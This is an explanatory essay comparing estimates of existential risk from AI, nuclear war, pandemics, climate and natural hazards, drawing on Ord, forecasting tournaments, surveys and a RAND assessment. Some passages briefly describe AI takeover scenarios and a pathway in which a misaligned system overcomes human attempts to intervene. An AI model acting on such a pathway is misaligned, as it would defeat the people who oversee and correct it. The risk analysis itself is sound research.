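A nuclear exchange could be over before anyone managed to stop it, but the darkened sky would clear within years. People have decades to cut emissions and prevent extreme heating, though the heat would last far longer than the decision that caused it. An AI takeover could leave every factory standing and most people alive, and still offer the worst prospects of recovery, so Ord can rank AI first without estimating how many people it would kill. Giving each route a single score for reversibility hides these differences. They also matter for OpenAI and the European Union, which both consider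 irreversibility when they choose which AI risks to monitor.

### Could the survivors rebuild?

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that people disagree very widely on this, with little information to go on. Some put the chance of recovery at 99.9 per cent, while others see a 90 per cent chance that humanity would not recover. Suppose that a hazard has a 1 per cent chance of causing a global collapse. On the optimists' figure, the resulting existential risk is

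0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

That is a tenth of Ord's estimate for supervolcanoes. On the pessimists' figure, it is

0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, or about 1 in 110,

which is nine times his estimate for nuclear war.

One argument for recovery is the number of survivors. A nuclear war that killed 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people would leave about 3 billion, roughly the population in 1960. The Black Death killed about a third of Europeans, and Ord points out that it did not cause even a regional collapse. Food would be desperately short in many places, but less so in others. Ord's examples are New Zealand and south-eastern Australia, which have long coastlines and good fishing. He sees no clear reason why industrial society in New Zealand would end, even if it could no longer import microprocessors.

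Knowledge is another reason to hope that humanity could recover. People in different parts of the world independently built civilisations more than five times, without ever having seen one. Survivors of a modern collapse would start with books, tools, and crops and animals that farmers had bred over thousands of years.

They would probably also have a great deal of time. Koehler suggested to Ord that a humanity without civilisation would face roughly the natural risk of extinction again, and he broadly agreed. In a 2019 paper, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall put that risk below 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. Let r be the chance per century that the survivors rebuild, and x the chance per century that they die out. If both are small and stay constant, the chance that they rebuild before they die out is approximately

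r / (r + x).

Even if r is only 1 per cent, this comes to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.000115), or about 99 per cent, so recovery is likely even if it is slow. The pessimists are right only if something permanently blocks recovery or x is much higher than it was for our ancestors.

The most plausible obstacles to recovery concern industry. Civilisation arose several times, but the industrial revolution happened only once, and some people think it depended on particular features of technology and politics. Wiblin raised the worry that survivors would lack fossil fuels because earlier generations had burned them. Survivors could salvage metal, but they would still need fuel to work it. Books would be of little use if survivors could not read them or spare anyone from farming to apply them. As for x, Ord accepts that a world wrecked by extreme heating might be more dangerous than the one in which humans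 evolved. The survivors might also be worse at living without modern supplies than people who had never depended on them.

History can't settle the matter because civilisation is too recent. Humanity has survived for 2,000 centuries, but it has farmed for only about 100, had cities and writing for about 50, and had industry for about two. Humanity's long survival implies that the risk of natural extinction is tiny, but the same reasoning would allow a risk of 2 per cent per century for civilisation with cities and 50 per cent for industrial society. Earlier collapses are also poor evidence. The fall of Rome was a political breakdown in one region. Most people there survived it, and it did not affect China or the Americas.

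Some of the disagreement is about how far civilisation would have to fall. Ord has in mind a world with no civilisation anywhere, like that of 15,000 years ago, and finds it very hard to see how nuclear war could cause that. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, has been more concerned with a fall to a pre-industrial level. That would be easier to recover from but is also more likely, so it could contribute more risk in total. A rebuilt industrial society might also hold worse values, which would matter for Ord's endpoint but not for extinction. After a war or pandemic that left hundreds of millions alive, recovery looks more likely than not, but the evidence is too weak to support a figure like 99.9 per cent.

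### Extinction alone, and the critics

A 2025 review article in the journal *Cambridge Prisms: Extinction* addresses the narrower question of what could kill everyone and how likely that is. It describes nuclear war as unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken humanity's ability to respond to other threats. The article finds it implausible that pollution, deforestation or resource depletion would directly cause extinction. It concludes that it would be very difficult for even several catastrophes together to kill everyone.

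The review and Ord are closer on nuclear war than his figure of 1 in 1,000 suggests. In his 2024 talk, Ord said there was no known scientific pathway from a war with current arsenals to extinction, nor a solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation. His figure mostly reflects the possibility that scientists have missed something.

The two are further apart on engineered pandemics. The review compares Ord's 1 in 30 with a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who thought extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely but would not rule it out. Ord's wider endpoint explains little of this gap, because his main argument is about people who might try to kill everyone. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and climate change are both too high. Ord moved towards Thorstad's view on climate in 2024, then seems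 to have moved partly back. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that 1 in 1,000 may be too high for other environmental damage, although its author admits to having no real argument for this.

Any ranking of uncertain estimates also tends to exaggerate whatever comes top. Suppose ten hazards each carry a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and an analyst's estimate for each is equally likely to be correct, ten times too high or ten times too low. There is about a 98 per cent chance, or 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, that at least one estimate is ten times too high, which would put a hazard at 1 in 100 at the top of the list although all ten are equally dangerous. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. It distorts estimates most where evidence is weakest, so it is a bigger problem for Ord's figures on AI and engineered pandemics than for his figure on asteroids, whose paths astronomers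 can plot. It is a reason to lower the top estimates somewhat, but it doesn't show which of them are wrong.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects the use of such numbers for AI, but accepts that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) explains that these probabilities are hard to test because the usual method, setting a deadline and waiting, does not work for a prediction that everyone will die. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called a 10 per cent chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

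Similar percentages can also describe different predictions. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic whom Harford also quotes, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Ord's 10 per cent covered a century and included futures in which people survive but lose control. Forecasters asked separately about particular death tolls do not always rank the hazards as Ord does.

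## Forecasting surveys: how the death toll asked about changes the order

Ord gave each hazard one number for one outcome, but Sandberg and Bostrom had already asked about several. Their *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) reports the answers that participants gave at a conference on catastrophic risk in Oxford that July. For each hazard, participants guessed the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. The table gives the median answers. Its last column, added here, divides the figure for extinction by the figure for at least a billion deaths.

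| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
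| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |

For a million deaths, natural pandemics rank second and AI seventh. For extinction, AI shares first place with weapons based on molecular nanotechnology (hypothetical devices built atom by atom), and natural pandemics drop to seventh. Wars rank first in the first two columns but third for extinction.

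The ratios in the last column explain the changes in order. Each is a rough estimate of e, the chance in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' model that a global catastrophe goes on to cause extinction. For AI the two medians are equal, giving a ratio of 1, which would imply that any system that killed a billion people would also kill everyone else. For a natural pandemic the ratio is one in a hundred. These ratios are only suggestive, because the median answers in the two columns may come from different people.

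The order depends partly on how the rows are worded. Sandberg and Bostrom asked about the total killed in all wars, but about the single biggest pandemic of each kind. Dozens of small wars could together kill more than a million people by 2100, so the 98 per cent estimate is unsurprising. Ten pandemics that each killed 200,000 people would not count, because none reached a million. Nuclear wars appear twice, in their own row and among all wars. Climate change has no row, though several participants added it under "other risks".

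The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes, so they probably took such risks more seriously than most scientists would. Sandberg and Bostrom call the survey informal and do not state how many people took part. They left out blank answers, although some blanks may have meant zero. If a third of the participants skipped a row because they thought the risk was zero, the true median would be close to the lower quartile of the remaining answers. The median for extinction from all causes was 19 per cent. Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take all the results "with a grain of salt".

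### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute made a more careful attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolved within about two years. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, said he wanted to know whether other people would arrive at numbers like Ord's (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

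The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants also had to explain their reasoning, and wrote more than five million words.

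Forecasters can't be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the money. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results, participants could instead earn money for arguments that persuaded others, accurate forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and correct guesses about what other participants would predict. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. He treats its forecasts of biological catastrophes as the gold standard but warns that they may still be wrong.

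Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives the exact definitions. A catastrophe kills at least 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, or about 800 million people today. Extinction means a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The five-year limit can exclude slower disasters. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the Black Death killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades, so it might not have qualified. Extreme heating could also kill a very large number of people without killing a tenth of humanity within any five-year period.

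The organisers feared that debating catastrophe and extinction from pathogens might produce dangerous information, so they asked about these risks only in separate surveys before and after the tournament, and did not ask for reasons. The figures below come from the second survey, which was answered by 73 superforecasters but only seven biorisk experts.

| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
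|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 12% | 2% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that extinction from AI was five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Engineered and natural pathogens also switch order between the superforecasters' rankings for catastrophe and extinction. Experts ranked AI first for both outcomes, but nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens switch order in their rankings.

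That last swap is weak evidence because the expert figure for each hazard comes from specialists in that hazard. The expert columns therefore combine the answers of several small groups, and seven people supplied the 1 per cent for engineered pathogens. Williams also reports that every group in the tournament rated biological risk below both AI and nuclear war, which is hard to reconcile with expert figures of 1 per cent for engineered pathogens and 0.55 per cent for nuclear war.

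The two groups nearly agreed on natural hazards such as asteroids, both putting the chance of extinction at about 0.004 per cent. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that experts therefore do not simply exaggerate everything. The groups differed over things that had never happened, which, unlike natural hazards, have no long record to consult.

Dividing extinction by catastrophe, as before, helps to locate the disagreement:

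| Cause | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 25% | 19% |
| Nuclear weapons | 7% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 33% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.2% |

On AI, the experts and superforecasters disagree mainly about whether a catastrophe will happen. The experts consider one six times as likely as the superforecasters do, but both groups' forecasts imply a chance of about a fifth to a quarter that a catastrophe would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. On engineered pathogens, they disagree mostly about whether a catastrophe would end in extinction. The experts consider a catastrophe about four times as likely as the superforecasters do, but their estimate of the chance that it would then end in extinction is about 27 times as high. If the seven experts are at all typical, much of the argument about engineered pandemics is about isolated communities and other last defences,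 and less is about how an outbreak might start.

### The clash with Ord

Superforecasters put extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.074 per cent and from engineered pathogens at 0.01 per cent, a ratio of

0.074 / 0.01 = 7.4.

Ord has the two the other way round. His estimates for the same hazards give a ratio of

(1/1,000) / (1/30) = 0.03, or about 1 to 33.

The ratios differ by a factor of about 250 (or about 220 if Ord's 1 in 30 is rounded to 3 per cent). Almost all of the difference comes from the estimates for disease. Ord's 0.1 per cent for nuclear war is close to the superforecasters' 0.074 per cent, but his estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times theirs.

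Ord also counts collapses from which civilisation never recovers, but this can explain only part of the gap between his estimate and the superforecasters'. They gave a 0.8 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity. Even if civilisation never recovered from any such event, their chance of an existential catastrophe would be about 0.8 per cent, a quarter of Ord's figure.

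Counting collapses would also raise the figure for nuclear war. Suppose that humanity fails to recover from one in ten of the catastrophes that fall short of extinction, whatever their cause. The superforecasters' figures would then become

nuclear weapons: 0.074 + 0.1 × (4 − 0.074) ≈ 0.47 per cent

engineered pathogens: 0.01 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.01) ≈ 0.09 per cent.

Nuclear war still leads by about 5 to 1. To reverse the order, survivors of a pandemic would have to be much less likely to rebuild than survivors of a nuclear war, although a pandemic leaves buildings and farmland intact. Even in the most extreme case, where humanity always recovers from nuclear war and never from a pandemic, the ratio is 0.074 to 0.8, or about 1 to 11, well short of Ord's.

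So the endpoints explain little of the disagreement, and most of it must be about disease itself. Neither side has published its full reasons, but the superforecasters' arguments on related questions give some idea of their thinking. Williams reports that many participants saw little strategic value in biological weapons, because nobody can aim them and other weapons are available. That is a good reason to doubt that a government would use one on a large scale, but a weaker answer to Ord, who worries mainly about a person who wants to kill everyone and would not need to aim.

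The superforecasters' 0.01 per cent was also unstable. Their median was about ten times higher in the survey before the tournament, and Williams notes that the fall remains among people who answered both times. The earlier figure would have put engineered pathogens roughly level with nuclear war. The tournament is therefore fairly good evidence that superforecasters reject a risk as high as 1 in 30, but poor evidence that they have a settled view of which hazard is worse.

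The choice of endpoint could matter much more for AI, because Ord's estimate includes a takeover that kills nobody, which neither of the tournament's outcomes covers. Astral Codex Ten compares Ord's total of about 16 per cent with the tournament's 6 and 1 per cent as if all three were chances of extinction, but part of the gap arises because Ord's figure also includes outcomes other than extinction.

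A follow-up project by the institute, with 22 people who held strong views on AI, suggests how large the effect can be. The worried participants put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent, a 250-fold difference. The institute then asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including extinction, the loss of at least half of humanity and a large fall in human wellbeing. The worried group said 40 per cent and the sceptics said 30. Because the institute changed both the outcome and the period, it isn't clear from the answers which change mattered more. Karger thinks the two groups' disagreement is largely about when AI will become dangerous.

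### Who took part, and why so few changed their minds

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. These hazards have little in common physically, so the pattern probably reflects a general view of how fragile the world is. One person's answers about three hazards therefore contain less information than three independent judgements. The totals also depend heavily on who takes part, because a panel of pessimists would raise most of the figures together.

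The experts were an unusual group. The institute recruited some of them through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives such risks high priority, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. A reader commenting on the announcement wrote that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, against 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were especially open to unorthodox ideas. The superforecasters may be an unusual sample too. Astral Codex Ten points to a very similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the estimated probability of a global catastrophe was 30 per cent in summer 2022, compared with the superforecasters' estimate of 9 per cent.

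Months of argument did little to bring the groups' views closer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants reasoned ideally, since each side would then have treated the other's considered opinion as evidence and moved towards it. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will come soon enough to show that they were wrong. Consistent with that explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

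Participants offered simpler explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more concerned about AI than most, wrote that participants' efforts to persuade each other were spread too thinly over 59 questions, and that he had met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He interacted with only a small share of the participants, so others may have met such experts. Commenters on the announcement recalled slow written exchanges with people they hardly knew, and said that effort had declined by the time the two groups met.

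The follow-up on AI makes it harder to attribute the disagreement to the format. Its 22 participants spent some 50 to 100 hours on a single subject and, in Karger's view, came to understand one another's arguments, but they barely changed their estimates. The institute also searched for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups closer. The most effective one it found would be expected to close only about one of the 25 percentage points between them. A war between major powers would change the worried group's estimates considerably, perhaps because governments would then put more money into AI. Forecasts about AI therefore depend partly on forecasts about war, which resembles Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' idea of war as a risk factor.

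### Odds and percentages

The institute also surveyed the public and found that the form of the question could affect estimates more than any argument. When it asked people for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude. A fall of that size would turn 2 per cent into 1 in 50 million.

Anchoring is the likely cause. People who see a percentage scale tend to think of numbers between 1 and 99, while odds make them think of lotteries. Another possibility, raised in the discussion below the announcement, is that the examples of very rare events lowered the answers more than the odds format did.

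An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the effect were a thousandfold instead of a millionfold, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for AI would become about 1 in 260,000. Neither had data on how the experts and superforecasters would have answered in odds.

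Question wording probably affects answers most for the rarest events, where a percentage scale is hardest to use. It could therefore change the order of hazards, which would stay the same only if wording changed every answer by a similar factor. The figures for extinction would also be less reliable than those for catastrophe, and small differences near the bottom of the list would be less reliable still. The superforecasters' ratio of 7.4 between nuclear war and engineered pathogens is calculated from two extinction figures.

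### How the forecasts have held up

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual participants were less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend.

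Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Across that question and three on tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting cheaper clean hydrogen and far more carbon capture than there was in 2024.

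There is little evidence that the experts' higher figures for AI risk are more accurate, because the institute found no relationship between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk. The danger also depends on more than how fast AI progresses. After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level, would exist by 2070. Their median estimate for extinction from AI rose from 0.38 to 1 per cent, which was still only a third of the experts' figure.

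A rise of that size could still change their ranking for catastrophes. If their figure for an AI catastrophe rose in proportion, it would go from 2 per cent to about 5, overtaking the 4 per cent for nuclear weapons, and AI would rank first at both death tolls. But they might not revise it. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most kept their forecasts.

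In a more recent study, the institute asked 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 superforecasters how advances in language models would affect the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert thought that certain AI milestones would raise the risk from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent a year, and that safeguards could bring it back almost to 0.3 per cent. Over 25 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 7 per cent if the risk stayed at the lower rate and 31 per cent if it stayed at the higher. But the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was 8,000 times as many deaths, and a fivefold rise in the risk of these smaller epidemics would not necessarily raise the risk of extinction by the same factor.

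## RAND's 2024 assessment for the US government: reach and quality of evidence

The 2022 tournament estimated a probability for every hazard, including one on which its experts and superforecasters differed a hundredfold. In 2024, Willis and colleagues at RAND assessed much the same hazards for the US government. They focused mainly on the kinds of harm each hazard could do, how far the harm would reach, and how good the evidence about it was, rather than on probabilities.

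### Six hazards and four kinds of harm

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 called for an assessment covering the next 30 years. The government then had to write a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe and test it in a national exercise. The Department of Homeland Security published RAND's assessment around the end of October 2024, and Pielke describes it as the first of its kind.

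The assessment covers AI, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The Act refers only to "emerging technologies" in general, which Willis and colleagues took to mean AI and synthetic biology. They discussed synthetic biology under pandemics, so their summary puts natural and engineered pandemics in the same row. They reviewed only unclassified, non-sensitive literature and ran their database searches in September 2023.

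RAND considered four kinds of harm for each hazard: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. It looked beyond deaths because a hazard could kill relatively few people and still bring organised society to a halt. One of its thresholds is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. The 1918 influenza pandemic easily passes this threshold, though it killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Heart disease, which kills more than 20 million people a year, also passes if the threshold is taken literally. RAND therefore reserves the term "global catastrophic risk" for new events that might cause civilisation to collapse.

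| Hazard | Most significant consequence | Likelihood | Evidence | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Worsens the other hazards; could destabilise societies and disempower people | Deeply uncertain | Few data, little rigorous modelling | Increasing |
| Asteroids and comets | Global destruction, possibly extinction | Once in about 10 million years for the largest class | Geological record and astronomical observations | Constant or decreasing |
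| Climate change | Death, disruption and damaged ecosystems | Below 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Good on near-term temperatures, weak on tipping points | Increasing |
| Nuclear war | Billions of deaths, possibly extinction | From negligible to above 80% this century | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Increasing |
| Pandemics | Death, illness and social disruption | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidental or engineered ones | Increasing |
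| Supervolcanoes | Damage to the environment and ecosystems | Once in about 15,000 years | Good on regional effects, weak on global ones | Constant |

Nobody could rank all six hazards from the likelihood column. Only asteroids and supervolcanoes have frequencies, and over the Act's 30 years these give

supereruption: 1 − (1 − 0.000067)³⁰ ≈ 0.002, or 1 in 500

largest asteroids: 30 / 10,000,000 = 0.000003, or 3 in a million.

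The eruption is about 670 times as likely, so it would remain the more likely event even if the estimates were considerably wrong. But these are the chances that each event happens, not that it kills a given share of humanity.

The last column is easier to fill in, because an analyst can often tell which way a risk is moving without knowing its size. The risk from asteroids may fall as astronomers find more of them and space agencies learn to deflect them. Nuclear risk is probably rising, because governments are building more weapons and finding it harder to agree on limits. The entries for pandemics and AI are more definite than the reasoning behind them. Travel and the spread of biotechnology make outbreaks more likely, but vaccines and detection are improving, and Willis and colleagues say it is unclear how much the overall risk is growing. They list AI risk as increasing, but write elsewhere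 that the uncertainty is too large to determine the change with any confidence.

### The map of reach and evidence

The report's best-known comparison is a figure that plots hazards from regional to global consequences on the horizontal axis, and from good evidence at the bottom to poor evidence at the top on the vertical axis. Several hazards appear more than once. Small asteroids are regional and large ones global, and the figure also separates natural pandemics from intentional ones, and AI's effects on other hazards from unaligned artificial general intelligence.

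Willis and colleagues give unaligned AI and engineered pandemics as examples of global hazards with poor evidence, and natural pandemics, large asteroids and the worldwide effects of a supereruption as examples with good evidence. They also class nuclear war as global but include it in neither group. This fits the mixed evidence on nuclear war, since physicists know what a nuclear explosion does to a city, but nobody can say reliably whether a war will start or how badly harvests would fail afterwards.

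The figure does not show likelihood or severity, so a hazard in the top right corner is not necessarily the worst. It is meant to match hazards with kinds of response. For regional hazards with good evidence, governments can use the emergency plans they already have. Global hazards with good evidence need international cooperation. Where the evidence is poor, the team recommends research, exercises, and strategies that would work tolerably well in many futures.

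This is sensible, but it can favour well-studied hazards. RAND recommends that countries develop plans once an assessment has adequate evidence behind it, a condition that a small asteroid meets and an AI catastrophe does not. RAND also marks response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI, because how AI could cause a catastrophe is so uncertain. That goes too far, since RAND notes in the same report that civil defence, capable government and a resilient society would help with many of the hazards and possibly all of them. People who lose their food supply need stored food, for example, whether the cause is a volcanic eruption or AI.

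### What weak evidence does to a ranking

An analyst can treat the quality of evidence as one more criterion or as a measure of how uncertain the answers on the other criteria are, and this choice can reverse a ranking.

Suppose that two hypothetical hazards would be equally severe, and that the middle estimate for each is a 1 in 1,000 chance this century. Researchers have studied the first one closely. They think the true figure is equally likely to be 1 in 2,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 500. The second is poorly studied, and the figure could equally well be 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. If the analyst awards marks for evidence, the first hazard wins, since the two are level on everything else. If the analyst uses the evidence only to set the ranges, the averages are

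well-studied hazard: (0.0005 + 0.001 + 0.002) / 3 ≈ 0.0012

poorly studied hazard: (0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.0037.

Although the middle estimate has not changed, the second hazard now comes out about three times as high because the possibility of 1 in 100 raises the average.

The second treatment is better for judging danger, since ignorance about a hazard doesn't make it safer. But that doesn't mean poorly studied hazards should always rank higher. An analyst might believe that most dangers nobody has observed turn out to be small, and so give the 1 in 10,000 figure a weight of 90 per cent and each of the others 5 per cent. The average is then about 0.0006, half that of the well-studied hazard. This is the same worry as the optimiser's curse in Ord's table. The lower figure comes from a disputable belief about unobserved dangers in general, not from the lack of evidence alone.

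Willis and colleagues warn against confusing low confidence with low probability. They have medium confidence in their understanding of how people recover from catastrophes, but low confidence in what anyone knows about how a hazard would lead to the collapse of civilisation or to extinction. Their statement that nuclear war could end in extinction therefore concerns the science they trust least. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps the two apart by using words such as "likely" for probability and a separate scale for confidence. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox recommend this practice to everyone who studies existential risk.

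Better evidence of what AI can do doesn't always narrow the range of views on what will follow, either. By May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) could describe AI systems that write and debug software, analyse technical material and help to plan scientific work. Yet FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) still sets out three competing views of where AI is heading: that it is overhyped, that it is a powerful but manageable technology, and that it could develop into something beyond human control.

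### Why the RAND team did not centre probabilities

The first of two reasons Willis and colleagues give is a shortage of evidence. AI has never caused a catastrophe, supereruptions are rare and happened long ago, and scientists poorly understand some of the processes behind extreme climate change. The team doubted that even careful methods of questioning experts would help much with such risks, and expected to have low confidence in any estimates for the foreseeable future.

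The team's second reason for not ranking the hazards by probability is that they arise in different ways. An asteroid follows an orbit, while a nuclear war results from decisions. Putting both on one probability scale would, the team writes, "submerge more information than it would reveal". The team instead asked the same questions about each hazard: how it could unfold, what it would do, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence was. The answers show which links in a causal chain are well understood and where someone could break the chain. The report includes the probabilities the team found, such as survey estimates for AI, but doesn't use them to rank the hazards.

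The way researchers produce these numbers gives the first reason a good deal of support. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. About 45 per cent of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. They also informally rated ten methods, five of which show the pattern.

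| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models and extrapolation from past events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Large scientific models, adapted to extreme cases | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys that average expert opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

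Researchers had adapted large models to study asteroids, climate change and pandemics, but not AI. A list with estimates for both asteroids and AI therefore compares the output of an astronomical model with an opinion, though the two may look equally precise.

Two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from a laboratory accident, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. Historical records can also mislead. If an asteroid of a given size had a 0.4 per cent chance of striking each year, there would still be a 67 per cent chance (0.996¹⁰⁰) of a century without a strike. Beard and colleagues describe how counting near misses can correct for such quiet periods. No similar method fully corrects for the fact that a disaster that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it.

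They are more hopeful than the RAND team about structured questioning. Their main example is the Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer in several rounds. After each round, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, people with extreme answers must justify them, and everyone may revise. The questioning can greatly affect what experts say. When David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural illness that kills a billion people, they were inclined to reject the idea. He challenged them to name a fundamental reason why it couldn't happen, and asked what such a disease would have to be like. Only one still called it impossible, now because they thought public health measures would always be good enough.

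The 2022 tournament used several of these methods, and the two groups' estimates still ended far apart. That supports the RAND team's doubts about getting one reliable number, but it is a weaker argument for leaving numbers out, because knowing that estimates differ a hundredfold is useful to decision-makers.

### A budget is also a ranking

Governments spend money on these hazards whether or not they have ranked them, so someone must decide between them. Beard and colleagues argue that setting priorities and trading one risk against another requires numbers. FAS argues that policymakers cannot avoid making assumptions about AI's future and can only choose whether to state them openly enough for others to test.

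The reply is right, though a budget ranks projects and not hazards. The benefit of a project is roughly

chance of the hazard × harm if it happens × fraction of the risk that the project removes.

Suppose that the same sum would remove half the risk from asteroids or 1 per cent of the risk from AI, and that the two catastrophes would do equal harm. A government that chooses the asteroid project is acting as if the asteroid risk were at least a fiftieth of the AI risk. Ord estimates the asteroid risk at one hundred-thousandth of the AI risk. Even if his figure for AI is a thousand times too high, the AI project would do twice as much good. A very rough estimate can therefore be enough to decide a case like this one, and a government that refuses to state an estimate is still making an assumption about the relative risks.

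In other cases the fraction matters more. Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent a supereruption, so spending on prevention would achieve little however likely one is. Their survey of possible measures provides part of the information needed to set a budget, and measures that help against every hazard don't require a ranking of hazards. Their approach is incomplete when money can go to only one hazard, as with a system for deflecting asteroids.

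The harm term also depends on a moral judgement. The team cites an estimate that 80 trillion people may live in the future, about 10,000 for each person alive now. Someone who counts them all equally would treat extinction as some 10,000 times worse than the deaths of the present population alone, a difference large enough to outweigh most differences in probability. That weighting could be rejected by someone who thinks governments owe more to people already suffering. The team wanted a framework that both could accept, which is hard to do with a single ranked list.

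### A failure-mode analysis without scores

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) uses the idea of failure modes from engineering. A standard failure mode and effects analysis lists the ways a system can fail, then usually scores each for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection. The paper assigns no calibrated scores for occurrence or detectability, and no probability of extinction, even for a single route.

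They instead describe pathways and barriers. A pathway may begin with a misaligned system, harmful use by people, a failing organisation or competitive pressure to deploy. To lead to extinction through a catastrophe, it must typically have serious real-world effects, spread widely, overcome attempts to intervene, and then prevent survival and recovery. Each step needs its own argument. Evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster doesn't establish that nobody would survive it, and a high score on a reasoning test is even weaker evidence of extinction risk.

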